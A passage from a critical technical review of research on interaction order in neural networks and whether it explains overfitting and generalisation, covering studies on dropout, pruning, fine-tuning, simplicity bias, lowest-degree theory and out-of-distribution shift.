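In another respect, it weakens the claim, because the peak comes from counting sets of variables, and any irregularity in the masked outputs will produce one. The peak is therefore not evidence that the network has learned patterns of five or six variables that fail on new data. The experiments with injected noise add little evidence, since noise in the weights or the image should make the outputs irregular and so produce a middle peak whether or not the hypothesis about generalisation is true.

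Cheng and colleagues' explanation fits this more modest reading. They suggest that a network learns some features that help with very few training examples and cause meaningless activity on all the others. They measured the two phases on test or validation inputs, where they would mostly see this side effect. To find the memorised patterns themselves, researchers would need to look at the training examples that the network memorised.

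A simple way to look for real structure in the middle orders is to divide the total strength at each order by the last column of the table. Pure, independent output noise would then give a flat line, provided that the researchers apply no threshold and use only AND effects. A bump at some order would need another explanation, such as learned patterns or errors that are not independent.

### Outside evidence on what networks learn first

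Research from outside the group also finds that networks learn simple structure first. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested this on text. They trained simplified transformers on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and generated new text from each model. The resulting "clones" of the dataset keep only the statistical interactions among a limited number of tokens, and the model's depth sets that limit. A model with n layers captures interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so one layer captures pairs and two layers capture triples.

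They then trained an ordinary BERT-like transformer on the original articles and tested it on the clones throughout training. For about 20 epochs, its loss was similar on all the clones. After about 60 epochs, its loss had levelled off on clones with only low-order interactions but was still falling on a clone with high-order interactions. They extended the analysis to a collection of short stories and to GPT models, which predict the next token.

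A smaller experiment by Rende and colleagues shows the steps more clearly. They generated sequences in which tokens interact in groups of four. A three-layer model's test loss first plateaued at the lowest level achievable with pairwise interactions, then at the lowest level achievable with three-token interactions, before the model learned the full pattern.

In this work, "order" is a property of the text, the number of tokens whose joint frequencies matter, whereas the Shanghai group measures how one network responds when parts of one input are masked. The results support the idea that networks learn low orders first, but they do not test whether training initially removes middle-order interactions. The later stage also differs from the Shanghai group's account, because the higher-order interactions were present in the text and learning them improved predictions on test data.

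Other work also suggests that networks learn simpler structure first. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training, cites a study by Refinetti and colleagues in which networks first learned differences between class averages, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complex statistics. It also cites Chang and Bergen, who found that language models develop a subnetwork for pairs of adjacent tokens early in training. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies a network trained to imitate another. With each of three activation functions, the network learned the target's first- and second-order components first and began learning the higher-order ones later.

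It is less clear that low order is the reason. *Position* points out that networks may simply learn frequent patterns first, and frequent patterns in natural data may tend to be low-order. In the earlier example of independent image patches, larger sets were also much rarer, so order and frequency were almost impossible to separate. An experiment could separate them by making one high-order pattern common and several low-order ones rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers seldom manipulate training data this way at a realistic scale because of the cost.

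### Does order add anything to the loss gap?

A useful warning would have to come earlier than the loss gap, take less computation or show something that the gap does not. The group has not shown that the order of interactions gives an earlier warning. Its first paper on the two phases places the start of overfitting "shortly into the second phase", which is defined to begin when the gap starts to grow.

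The point where the gap between training and test loss starts to grow is also not necessarily the right time to stop training. Suppose the training loss falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while the test loss falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The gap has tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15, but the network has improved on new data. The same paper reports that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase. The loss on held-out data is a better guide to when to stop than the gap or the order of the interactions.

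Measuring the order of interactions is also slow. Each network that Ren and colleagues studied trains in under 12 hours on one graphics card. At the speed they extracted interactions, checking 50 inputs after each of 256 epochs would take more than five days, and checking every tenth epoch would still take about as long as training.

The group has also proposed using interaction order to decide when to stop training language models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* studies supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of the answers they want. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Early in fine-tuning, for example within the first 1,000 steps, the models mostly lost high-order interactions that cancelled each other out. Later they gained new interactions of the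 same kind, and the loss gap grew.

The way the paper counts new interactions may exaggerate this second stage. The paper treats an interaction as preserved only if it has been salient at every step checked since fine-tuning began, and treats every other currently salient interaction as newly emerged. An interaction that was salient at the start, fell just below the threshold once and then returned therefore counts as new from then on. Weak and noisy interactions are the most likely to do this. The paper suggests that interactions could guide early stopping, but it would need to show that stopping on this signal gives better models than stopping on held-out loss.

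The order of interactions may be more useful for judging individual training examples. The loss gap is an average over whole data sets, and a network can have a low loss on a training image whether it has recognised the object or memorised the picture. If the network relies on higher-order interactions for memorised images, order could help to tell the two cases apart. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to find memorised examples and remove them from training.

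The first two-phase paper has some evidence for this from deliberately mislabelled training images. The networks used interactions of much higher order on these images than on ordinary ones. But the researchers had chosen the images on which an earlier network was least confident, so the images may have needed more complex interactions even with correct labels. A fairer test would compare the mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones on which the earlier network was equally unconfident. It would also need to show that order identifies memorised images better than something much easier to record, such as how late in training the network first classifies each image correctly.

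## Does changing a network's interactions change how well it generalises?

High-order interactions tend to appear as a network overfits, but they could be a by-product of overfitting rather than its cause. A stronger test of causation is to change the interactions and measure performance on new data. The Shanghai group and its collaborators ran all of these tests except one, which is an independent study of dropout, a common training technique.

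### Losses that steer interaction order

Deng and colleagues add a term to the training loss that encourages or suppresses multi-order interactions, whose order is the number of other variables visible as context. To target orders between r₁n and r₂n, they draw a random set S₁ of r₁n visible patches and a larger set S₂ that contains S₁ and has r₂n patches. For each class they compute

Δu = average of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)]

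Multiplying the output for S₁ by r₂/r₁ before subtracting it cancels any part of the output that grows in proportion to the number of visible patches. Suppose ten patches each add 1 to the output, with no interactions. With five patches in S₁ and eight in S₂, Δu is 8 − 1.6 × 5 = 0. If instead each visible pair of patches adds 1, the outputs are 10 and 28, and Δu is 28 − 1.6 × 10 = 12.

The encouraging loss makes the network classify images from Δu alone. The suppressing loss pushes the class probabilities computed from Δu towards being equal, so that Δu carries no information about the class.

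Δu only loosely targets interactions of orders r₁n to r₂n. Deng and colleagues prove that it is a weighted sum of multi-order interactions, plus a constant, with weights that rise steadily up to about order r₁n and fall to zero at about r₂n. When the range is 0.7n to n, about 70% of the total weight is therefore on orders below 0.7n. The trained networks still had roughly the intended distributions of interactions.

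### What happened to the loss gap

Deng and colleagues made "low-order" networks by suppressing interactions of orders 0.7n to n, and "high-order" networks by suppressing those of orders 0 to 0.5n. The table compares both with normally trained networks, and all of them use the VGG-16 design. The test loss is the training loss plus the gap.

| Network | CIFAR-10: training loss | Loss gap | Test loss | Tiny-ImageNet: training loss | Loss gap | Test loss |
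|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.059 | 0.396 | 0.455 | 0.226 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| Normal | 0.002 | 0.507 | 0.509 | 0.006 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| High-order | 0.002 | 0.614 | 0.616 | 0.011 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

AlexNet gave the same ranking, with gaps of 0.384, 0.580 and 0.761 on CIFAR-10 and 1.66, 2.76 and 2.88 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The low-order networks' smaller gap comes partly from fitting the training data less well, which alone would not be an improvement. But their test loss is also lower, by about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and a third on Tiny-ImageNet, so they do better on new data. On CIFAR-10, the high-order and normal networks have the same training loss, so a difference in fit cannot explain the difference between their gaps.

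The gain may be mostly in confidence rather than accuracy. Deng and colleagues describe the final test accuracies of their networks on tabular data as "surprisingly close". For the image classifiers they report losses, which depend heavily on how confident a network is when it is wrong. The loss for a wrong answer is 3.0 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 5%, and 6.9 if it gives 0.1%. A network with a training loss of 0.002 is almost certain about every training image and is probably overconfident on new ones. Two networks could therefore make the same number of mistakes and have very different test losses.

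As a control, researchers could stop a normal network early, when its training loss is 0.059, and compare its test loss with that of the low-order network. They could also divide each network's class scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, which corrects overconfidence without changing any prediction. If this rescaling removed the difference in test loss, steering the interactions would have changed the network's confidence but not what it recognises.

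### What else the losses change

The losses also change how a network responds to masked images. If the low-order network satisfied its suppressing loss perfectly, the differences between its class scores with 70% of the patches visible would be, on average, 70% of what they are for the complete image. It would therefore usually recognise an object with 30% of the patches masked. Training on partly hidden images is a well-known way to reduce overfitting, and it might explain the smaller gap without reference to interactions.

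For the high-order network, r₁ is zero, so the ratio r₂/r₁ is undefined. If the loss uses v(S₂) − v(∅) instead, it trains the network to give no useful answer when half the image is masked.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether networks use the overall structure of an object, by masking either random patches or only the area around the centre of the image. Low-order networks did about as well with random masking as with the surroundings masked, or better, while high-order networks did much better with only the surroundings masked. They conclude that high-order interactions capture global structure. But the losses train low-order networks to tolerate random masks and high-order networks to fail on them, so part of this result follows from the training.

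These experiments also don't directly test the claim that AND interactions among few variables generalise better, because a network can be low-order in the multi-order sense but high-order in the AND sense. Suppose that, among ten variables, a pair has a joint effect of 1 when everything else is masked and no joint effect once any other variable is visible. This is a purely low-order multi-order interaction, but representing it with AND interactions takes 256 effects of +1 or −1, of every order from 2 to 10, because the effects of larger sets have to cancel the pair's effect whenever other variables are visible.

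### The weakness at middle context sizes

The strength of multi-order interactions follows a U-shaped curve as more variables are visible as context, unless training is designed to change it. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) found that interactions in image classifiers and networks for tabular data were strong when less than about a tenth or more than about nine tenths of the variables were visible, and weak when about half were. The 2025 paper extends the finding to vision transformers, language models and networks for three-dimensional objects. The curve appears early in training, for instance by the tenth epoch, and then changes little.

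The explanation in the 2025 paper starts from the size of the training updates. There are "n − 2 choose m" contexts of m variables, so the gradient of a multi-order interaction, the direction in which training would change the weights, is an average of that many gradients. If these have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with each other, they largely cancel, and the average shrinks with the square root of their number. Including the weight of each order in the output, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

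(n − m − 1) / √(n − 2 choose m)

With ten variables, the signal at m = 4 is 7% of its value at m = 0, and it rises again to 11% at m = 8.

Deng and colleagues report checking the zero-mean assumption empirically. The assumption of no correlation is harder to believe, since two contexts that each contain half of an image share many patches. The formula also fails if n is the actual number of patches. With 256 patches, the middle orders would get about 10⁻³⁸ of the signal at order 0, and the highest order only 0.4%. They therefore replace n with a much smaller "effective" number, arguing that a network's features are highly redundant. The close match between theory and measurement depends on that choice.

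A simpler explanation is that averaging also shrinks the measured interaction, because joint effects of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. If the outputs for ten variables are independent random numbers with standard deviation s, the joint effect of a pair has standard deviation 2s in any single context. There is only one context of size 0 but 70 of size 4, so the averages have standard deviations of 2s and 0.24s. Random outputs therefore produce the U-shape too, although their joint effects are equally strong in every context. Taking absolute values before averaging would show whether real networks' joint effects at middle context sizes are weak or merely inconsistent in sign.

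This also explains why the finding is consistent with the many middle-order AND interactions that the group reports in untrained and overfitted networks. In the same random table, the total strength of the AND interactions peaks at order 6. That total sums the absolute effects of many sets, whereas the multi-order measure averages over many contexts, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Large AND patterns also raise multi-order interactions mainly when nearly all variables are visible, so they strengthen the right-hand side of the U.

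### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that dropout works by suppressing interactions. They write the interaction of two units as a sum over patterns, each containing both units and some of their context units. A pattern can take effect only if all its units stay on. If the pair and five of its ten context units stay on, 50% of the patterns with one context unit can still take effect, compared with 8% of those with three and 0.4% of those with five.

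The proof that the total interaction shrinks assumes that most of these contributions have the same sign. Otherwise dropout can strengthen an interaction. For example, if two units have a joint effect of 1 and a third unit cancels it, switching off the third restores the effect. The proof also only covers removing units from a fixed network. A network that trains with dropout could compensate by strengthening the surviving patterns.

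The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. Zhang and colleagues report that networks trained with dropout had weaker interactions, and that interactions were much stronger on overfitted examples. They also replaced dropout with a loss that directly penalises interaction strength, and found that it improved performance. This loss does not specifically target complex interactions. Most of the interaction strength was at low context sizes, and both dropout and the new loss reduced it there. If low-order interactions are the ones that generalise, it is not obvious why weakening them should help.

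Lengerich and colleagues independently reached a similar view of dropout. Large sets of variables far outnumber small ones, but the chance that all k variables in a set survive dropout at rate p is (1 − p)^k, so dropout acts most strongly against large sets. In the earlier example of 25 variables, dropping half leaves on average about 75 of the 300 pairs and about 4,200 of the 1,081,575 sets of eight. This reduces the ratio of sets of eight to pairs from about 3,600 to about 56. Lengerich and colleagues also compared dropout with other ways to reduce overfitting, and found it hard to suppress high-order interactions as selectively with those methods.

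The other methods against overfitting did not selectively remove high-order interactions, which suggests that a network can overfit less without losing these interactions disproportionately.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, study the "mean-field" kind, in which each weight has its own independent normal distribution. They approximate the random weights by adding noise to the inputs and early layers of an ordinary network. They then prove that high-order AND interactions are more sensitive to such noise, and that this makes them harder to learn.

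The approximation seems good. On MNIST, the distributions of the two networks' final-layer features differed by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.16, compared with 21.38 for a baseline that gave every feature the same normal distribution. That baseline is easy to beat, but the absolute error is also small.

In experiments on images and tabular data, Bayesian neural networks had weaker high-order interactions than ordinary ones. This shows that uncertain weights change interactions, but not that the change improves generalisation. On generalisation, Ren and colleagues cite earlier work, including that of Lengerich and colleagues, and say only that simpler interactions "might be an advantage". They also note that a Bayesian neural network can make its weights less uncertain to learn complex interactions if the task requires them.

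### Changing the early layers

In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues changed networks' early layers and found that these layers largely determine which inputs a network handles with unusually high-order interactions. They identified these "confusing samples" by the average order of their interactions, weighted by strength. When two networks shared the first nine layers of a ResNet-56, or the first block of a small BERT model, their confusing samples were similar even if the later layers started from different random weights. The confusing samples were also similar when a ResNet-32 and a ResNet-56 shared their first nine layers.

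The researchers conclude that the random initial values of the early layers determine which inputs are confusing. But they copied the early layers from networks they had already trained, so the experiment shows the influence of trained early layers. Testing the claim would require networks that share only their random starting weights and are then trained separately.

The measurement may also be biased towards finding similarity, because the input variables for images are features from inside the network. Two networks with the same early layers may therefore have nearly identical input variables.

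The most informative result for generalisation is that replacing a network's early layers moves the high-order interactions to other inputs, and so changes which samples are confusing, but has little effect on overall accuracy. These interactions may cause about as many errors wherever they appear, or they may be largely harmless. Comparing two networks' errors on inputs that are confusing for only one of them would help to distinguish these possibilities.

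### Pruning

Pruning removes weights from a trained network. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) prunes two CIFAR-10 classifiers step by step, without further training, and treats orders 1 to 3 as low. Accuracy stayed at about 92% up to a pruning ratio of 14.6% for ResNet-56 and 59.8% for VGG-19. At those ratios, the networks kept about 82% of their original low-order interaction strength but only 30% of the high-order strength. At ratios of 39.7% and 77.4%, respectively, accuracy had fallen to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, and only about 10% of the low-order and 1% of the high-order strength remained.

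The early stage of pruning is good evidence that accuracy does not depend on the particular high-order interactions that disappeared. Their positive and negative effects cancelled to a net effect of only 4% of their total strength, so removing them hardly changed the output for a complete image. The pruned networks may not have had fewer high-order interactions overall, because new ones can appear as old ones vanish. The later stage is less informative because a network that has lost nearly everything will score badly whichever interactions one counts.

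The study also removed single blocks or a share of the hidden features from six larger image classifiers and four language models (LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and a DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama-8B). Removals that hardly affected the test loss left about 70% of the strength of low-order interactions, while harmful removals left about 40%. For high-order interactions, the figures were 15% and 10%. The drop in low-order strength therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless pruning better than the drop in high-order strength.

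These experiments measure test accuracy and test loss but don't compare them with performance on the training data, so they show which interactions a network needs to work at all, not which ones overfit. The study also counts an interaction as generalisable if another model, trained independently and not on test data, has it too. By this measure, harmful pruning removed about 35% of the strength of the generalisable interactions, and harmless pruning removed about 10%.

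In a follow-up experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained two networks together from different random starting weights and penalised interactions that the two did not share. On Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 and AlexNet networks trained this way kept their accuracy at higher pruning ratios. This supports the idea that shared interactions are more robust, but resistance to pruning is not the same as a smaller loss gap.

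### Fine-tuning language models

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) tracks interactions during ordinary fine-tuning but does not manipulate them. The researchers fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models on labelling emotions in Reddit comments, two of the Qwen models on legal questions, and a Gemma model on general instructions.

The early stage, in which the models mostly lost high-order interactions, ended within about 1,000 steps, but it was short partly because of the set-up. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps covered the roughly 58,000 Reddit comments about once. Training then continued to 30 epochs, far more than many developers use, so later overfitting is unsurprising.

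In most cases, another model fine-tuned on the same data shared more than half of the strength of the interactions that survived fine-tuning, but almost none of the strength of those that disappeared. The study calls shared interactions generalisable, although two models could also share an interaction because both fit the same peculiarity of the training data.

The researchers also predicted the first word or word piece of each test answer from one group of interactions at a time. The preserved interactions gave a lower loss than the removed ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the preserved interactions are the "backbone" of the model's inference. Much of this difference arises because the removed effects cancel out. If they sum to zero, they give log-odds of 0, a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. Preserved effects that sum to +5, for example, give a probability of 99.3%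 and a loss of 0.007. The comparison shows which interactions determine the model's current answer, but not whether removing the others improved the model's performance on new data.

The paper tracks the loss gap and describes its growth as strongly correlated with the appearance of new high-order interactions. Both increase as fine-tuning continues, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. To test whether the interactions affect generalisation, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model for the same number of steps, penalise new high-order interactions in one copy, and compare how well the two copies answer held-out questions.

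## Do interactions predict behaviour on out-of-distribution data?

Zhou and colleagues address this question only in one sentence and a footnote, writing that an out-of-distribution sample "will be explained to contain some non-generalizable interactive concepts". But their test for a generalisable interaction compares its effects in training and test samples, so a researcher has to see the new data before sorting the interactions, and by then could check directly whether the network's answers are right. Because exact matching holds for every input, some set of interactions will account for any mistake after the fact.

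A network can also fail on new data without any unusual interactions. The earlier flamingo classifier relies on red features and a long beak. Scarlet ibises have both, but suppose the training photographs included none. A photograph of an ibis would then trigger a familiar interaction with its usual effect, and the classifier would wrongly answer "flamingo". Conversely, two unusual interactions of opposite sign can cancel and leave a correct answer unchanged.

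The group's tests of transfer, including those of He and colleagues, use new data from the training distribution. Nobody in the group appears to have used interactions to predict how well a network performs after a real change of distribution, such as photographs from a new camera or records from another country.

### The lowest-degree theory

Abbe and colleagues, at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, have a theory that does predict how a network behaves on unseen data. They train a network on one part of a space of possible inputs, leave out the rest, and ask which function the network computes on the unseen part. Each input variable is +1 or −1, so any function of the inputs is a weighted sum of products of variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product. Degree resembles the order of an interaction, but it describes the whole function rather than the network's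 response to masking one input.

In the simplest case, x1 is always +1 during training:

| x1 | x2 | In the training data? | Rule "x2" | Rule "x1·x2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −1 | +1 |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that prefers low degree picks x2. It is then right on every input if x2 is the true rule, but wrong on every unseen input if the true rule is x1·x2. The training data and the trained network are the same in both cases, so no measurement of the network's interactions can show which rule is true. Knowing that a network encodes low-order interactions is therefore not enough to predict whether it will work on new data.

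Whether the two rules produce different interactions depends on the baseline value. If researchers replace a masked variable with its average over the training data, the baseline for x1 is +1, its value in every training example. Masking x1 then changes nothing, so a network that computes x1·x2 has the same interactions as one that computes x2. With a baseline of 0, the first network has one interaction of order 2 and the second has one effect of order 1, but this requires running the network on a value of x1 that never appeared in training.

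To specify which function a network should learn, Abbe and colleagues add up the squared weights of the products at each degree and compare two functions from the highest degree down. The function with less weight at the first degree where they differ counts as simpler. For example, if x1 is always +1 in training and the true rule is x1·x2 + x1·x3·x4, then both x1·x2 + x3·x4 and x2 + x3·x4 fit the training data and have degree 2, but the second is simpler because it has less weight at degree 2. Exactly one function that fits the training data is simplest, because if there were two, their average would also fit and would be simpler than either.

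### Where the theory holds

Abbe and colleagues prove that three kinds of network approach this lowest-degree function. Their most general result covers the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. The proof assumes that the true rule depends on a fixed number of variables, while the number of hidden units and then the number of inputs, d, grow without limit. A random unit responds only weakly to products of many variables, because its squared weight on a product of k variables is about 1/d^k. With 15 inputs, that is 1/15 for a single variable and 1/225 for a pair. The network therefore needs much larger output weights to express high-degree terms, and gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights.

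This argument depends on the activation function, which determines how a unit responds to its total input. If units square their input, single variables have no advantage over pairs. With the common ReLU unit, low degree still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

The other two proofs concern linear networks. One network has a separate chain of weights for each input, and the other has two fully connected layers. Both proofs cover only linear rules in which one variable never changes during training. If the starting weights are small enough, the network represents that variable's effect as a constant. If the variable's true weight is c, the network's output is off by 2c whenever the variable takes its unseen value. For deeper fully connected linear networks, the result is a conjecture supported by experiments.

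Abbe and colleagues tested more realistic networks on rules with 15 input variables, training on every input outside the unseen part. They repeated each experiment ten times. A transformer in which every position can draw on every other came very close to the lowest-degree function on all three rules they tried. One rule was

x1·x2 − 1.25 x2·x3 + 1.5 x1·x3

and the training data contained only inputs for which x1·x2·x3 = 1. On these inputs, the rule equals x3 − 1.25 x1 + 1.5 x2, which is roughly what the transformer learned. On the unseen inputs, every product changes sign relative to its stand-in, so the learned function gives the exact negative of the right answer. Another rule was x1·x2, with the case x1 = x2 = −1 left out. The lowest-degree substitute is x1 + x2 − 1, which gives −3 where the right answer is +1.

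Other networks followed the theory less closely. An ordinary network with four hidden layers and a wide two-layer network learned mixtures of the lowest-degree function and the true one, and large learning rates could increase the true function's share. The preference for low degree could disappear when the inputs barely outnumbered the variables in the rule. A transformer learned a parity of four variables, one of them frozen, almost correctly when there were no other inputs, but quickly stopped doing so as the researchers added irrelevant ones.

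The results also changed with causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions, as in most current language models. A transformer with causal attention but no position information learned the product of the first two of 16 variables, with the first frozen, as 0.45 x2 + 0.55 x1·x2. On unseen inputs this gives about −0.1 x2 instead of the correct −x2. When the second variable was frozen instead, the transformer learned almost exactly the lowest-degree function. Six of the eight placements tested agreed with the theory. Adding position information reduced the largest departure from the theory from 0.55 to 0.17. These networks learned small logical rules from scratch, so it's uncertain how much of this applies to large language models.

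The theory does help explain why networks struggle with problems longer than those in training. Suppose a network learns the parity of 15 variables from inputs with at most six −1s, where an input's length is its number of −1s. Some function of degree 6 or less fits all of these inputs. Abbe and colleagues prove a lower bound on that function's average squared error over all inputs. In this example the bound is about 9 million, even though every correct answer is +1 or −1. Their four-layer network did not learn exactly this function, but the shorter the training inputs, the more weight it put on low-degree terms and the less on the full parity.

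*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the negative result. If the true rule uses a variable that never varied in training, the lowest-degree function that fits the data omits that variable and therefore differs from the true rule. The proof replaces the variable with its constant training value, which keeps the fit and lowers the degree profile.

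### Simple cues that mislead

Training data often contain several cues that predict the label, and the simplest may not remain predictive when the data change. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets to study which cues networks use. In one data set, each example has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict the label. For one coordinate, a single cut-off separates the two classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cut-offs.

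After training, the researchers shuffled some of the coordinates among the examples to break their link with the label. Shuffling all the complex coordinates didn't change the networks' predictions, but shuffling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. This held for three types of network, and a wider network still ignored the complex coordinates when there were 249 of them. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple coordinate was missing, so they could learn the complex rules.

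The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a 1 on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. All four had perfect accuracy on held-out images but would fail on new data in which the digits no longer matched the vehicles.

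Relying on the simple cue can lower accuracy even when the training and test data have the same distribution. In another experiment, the simple coordinate predicted only 95% of the labels, while the complex ones predicted all of them. Fully connected networks still used only the simple coordinate and got about 95% of the test examples right. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks made the predictions depend on the complex cues.

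These data sets are artificial, and real cues rarely predict the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that misleading cues in real data, such as an image's background, tend to be the simple ones. They prove that the preference for simple cues occurs in networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of their data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define and analyse the preference more generally for such networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the preference can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is harder for the network to learn than another.

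"Simple" does not mean low-order here. In the data set with 50 coordinates, the cut-off rule and the five-band rule each depend on a single coordinate, so both have order 1. (The researchers rotate the data before training, which mixes the coordinates for both kinds of rule.) Nobody has measured whether the digits involve lower-order interactions than the vehicles.

Masking could still be useful in such cases. Masking the vehicle patches of the stacked images, alone or jointly, would have almost no effect on the output, which would show that the network relies on the digit. Someone who knew from other sources that the digits may change could then predict the failure. They would need to know which variables the network uses and which of those are reliable, but knowing the order of the interactions would not help.

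### Rules that depend on few features

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which this kind of prediction is safe. It starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Aaronson and colleagues prefer "green" because it depends on one feature, whether the object is an emerald, while "grue" also depends on the time.

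Their theorem concerns rules that use at most k of n features. Suppose the true rule f is of this kind, and a learner sees m training examples, where

m ≥ C · [(V + k log n) / ε] · log(1/(δε))

C is a constant, ε is the acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. V is the VC dimension of the rules on k features, which is the largest number of inputs that such rules can label in every possible way. The k log n term accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter.

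Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-feature rule h that gets all the training examples right has an error rate of at most ε on new data. The new data may come from any distribution in which the features that h or f uses have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features may change in any way. For example, the colour of a photograph's corner pixel may change freely if neither the true rule f nor the learned rule h uses it.

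The proof relies on the fact that whether h and f agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If these features have the same joint distribution in training and test data, h and f disagree at the same rate in both, and the standard theorem for a single distribution bounds that rate.

A rule that fits the training data can fail on new data even when the features of the true rule keep their distribution. Suppose all features are 0 or 1, the true rule f is x1, and x2 is 0 throughout training. The rule "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1" fits the training data perfectly, but it is always wrong if x2 is always 1 in the new data. In the earlier example, if the true rule is x1·x2 and the network learns x2, the theorem correctly gives no guarantee, because x1 is part of the true rule and changes between training and test. In practice, nobody can check the condition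 completely, because it refers to the features of the true rule, which is unknown.

A more flexible version allows the distribution of the relevant features to shift somewhat. Any event that involves only these features and has a probability of at least ε in the new data must have had at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/r. Aaronson and colleagues also replace single features with a few directions in the input space, because rotating the data can turn a rule about one feature into a rule about all of them.

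### Few features and low order are different things

The theorem favours a network that computes an AND of five variables over one that adds up separate effects of 1,000 variables. The AND has order 5 and the sum only order 1, but the AND depends on just five features, while a change in any of the 1,000 could affect the sum. The theorem doesn't favour arbitrary rules on many features, however. If the learner may use any rule on k yes-or-no features, V is 2^k, which is 32 for five features and about a million for twenty.

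The sparsity that the Shanghai group describes does not satisfy the theorem's condition, because it applies to one input at a time. A network with few salient interactions on each input may still depend on thousands of features across all inputs.

There is still a possible argument for low-order interactions. If the joint distribution of a set of variables stays the same, so does that of every smaller set inside it, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose each of ten independent yes-or-no variables is "yes" half of the time in training and 60% of the time in new data. The largest change in the probability of any event, which is one measure of shift, is 0.10 for one variable, 0.11 for a pair, 0.18 for five variables and 0.26 for all ten. An interaction among many variables thus depends on combinations whose frequencies change more. This comparison works only when one set contains the other, because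 a single variable that changes completely shifts more than five others that hardly change.

Aaronson and colleagues also tested a real distribution shift, using 2024 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained on 80% of about 81,000 people in California and tested on about 59,000 in Texas. The model was logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, and weakening the penalty let it use more of the 711 columns. The accuracies are averages over five runs and give equal weight to both income groups.

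| Columns used | Held-out accuracy, California | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 100 columns and then falls by 9.5 percentage points, while held-out accuracy in California stays nearly flat. Held-out accuracy would therefore be almost no help in predicting the fall. The order of interactions wouldn't help either, because logistic regression computes the log-odds as a sum of separate column effects, so every model in the table has order 1.

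The number of columns may not be the cause of the fall either. Most of the fall, about 8 points, occurs between 604 and 702 columns, where the penalty becomes a thousand times weaker. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, and large weights on rare or unreliable columns could cause most of the fall. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association. They found that models with more columns included columns whose distributions differed more between the states. However, they checked each column separately, while the theorem concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features.

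### Adversarial attacks

Deng and colleagues came closest to testing this question with networks steered towards interactions of particular orders. They attacked these networks on two tabular data sets, one for predicting income from census records and one for detecting commercials in television news. The attack changes an input in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's loss, and limits how far the value in any column can move. The table gives the percentage of altered inputs that each network still classified correctly.

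| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

Low-order networks scored highest in all four settings, but only 3 to 5 points above normal ones. All the scores are also poor. Both tasks have two possible answers, so a classifier that always gave the more common one would score at least 50% under any attack.

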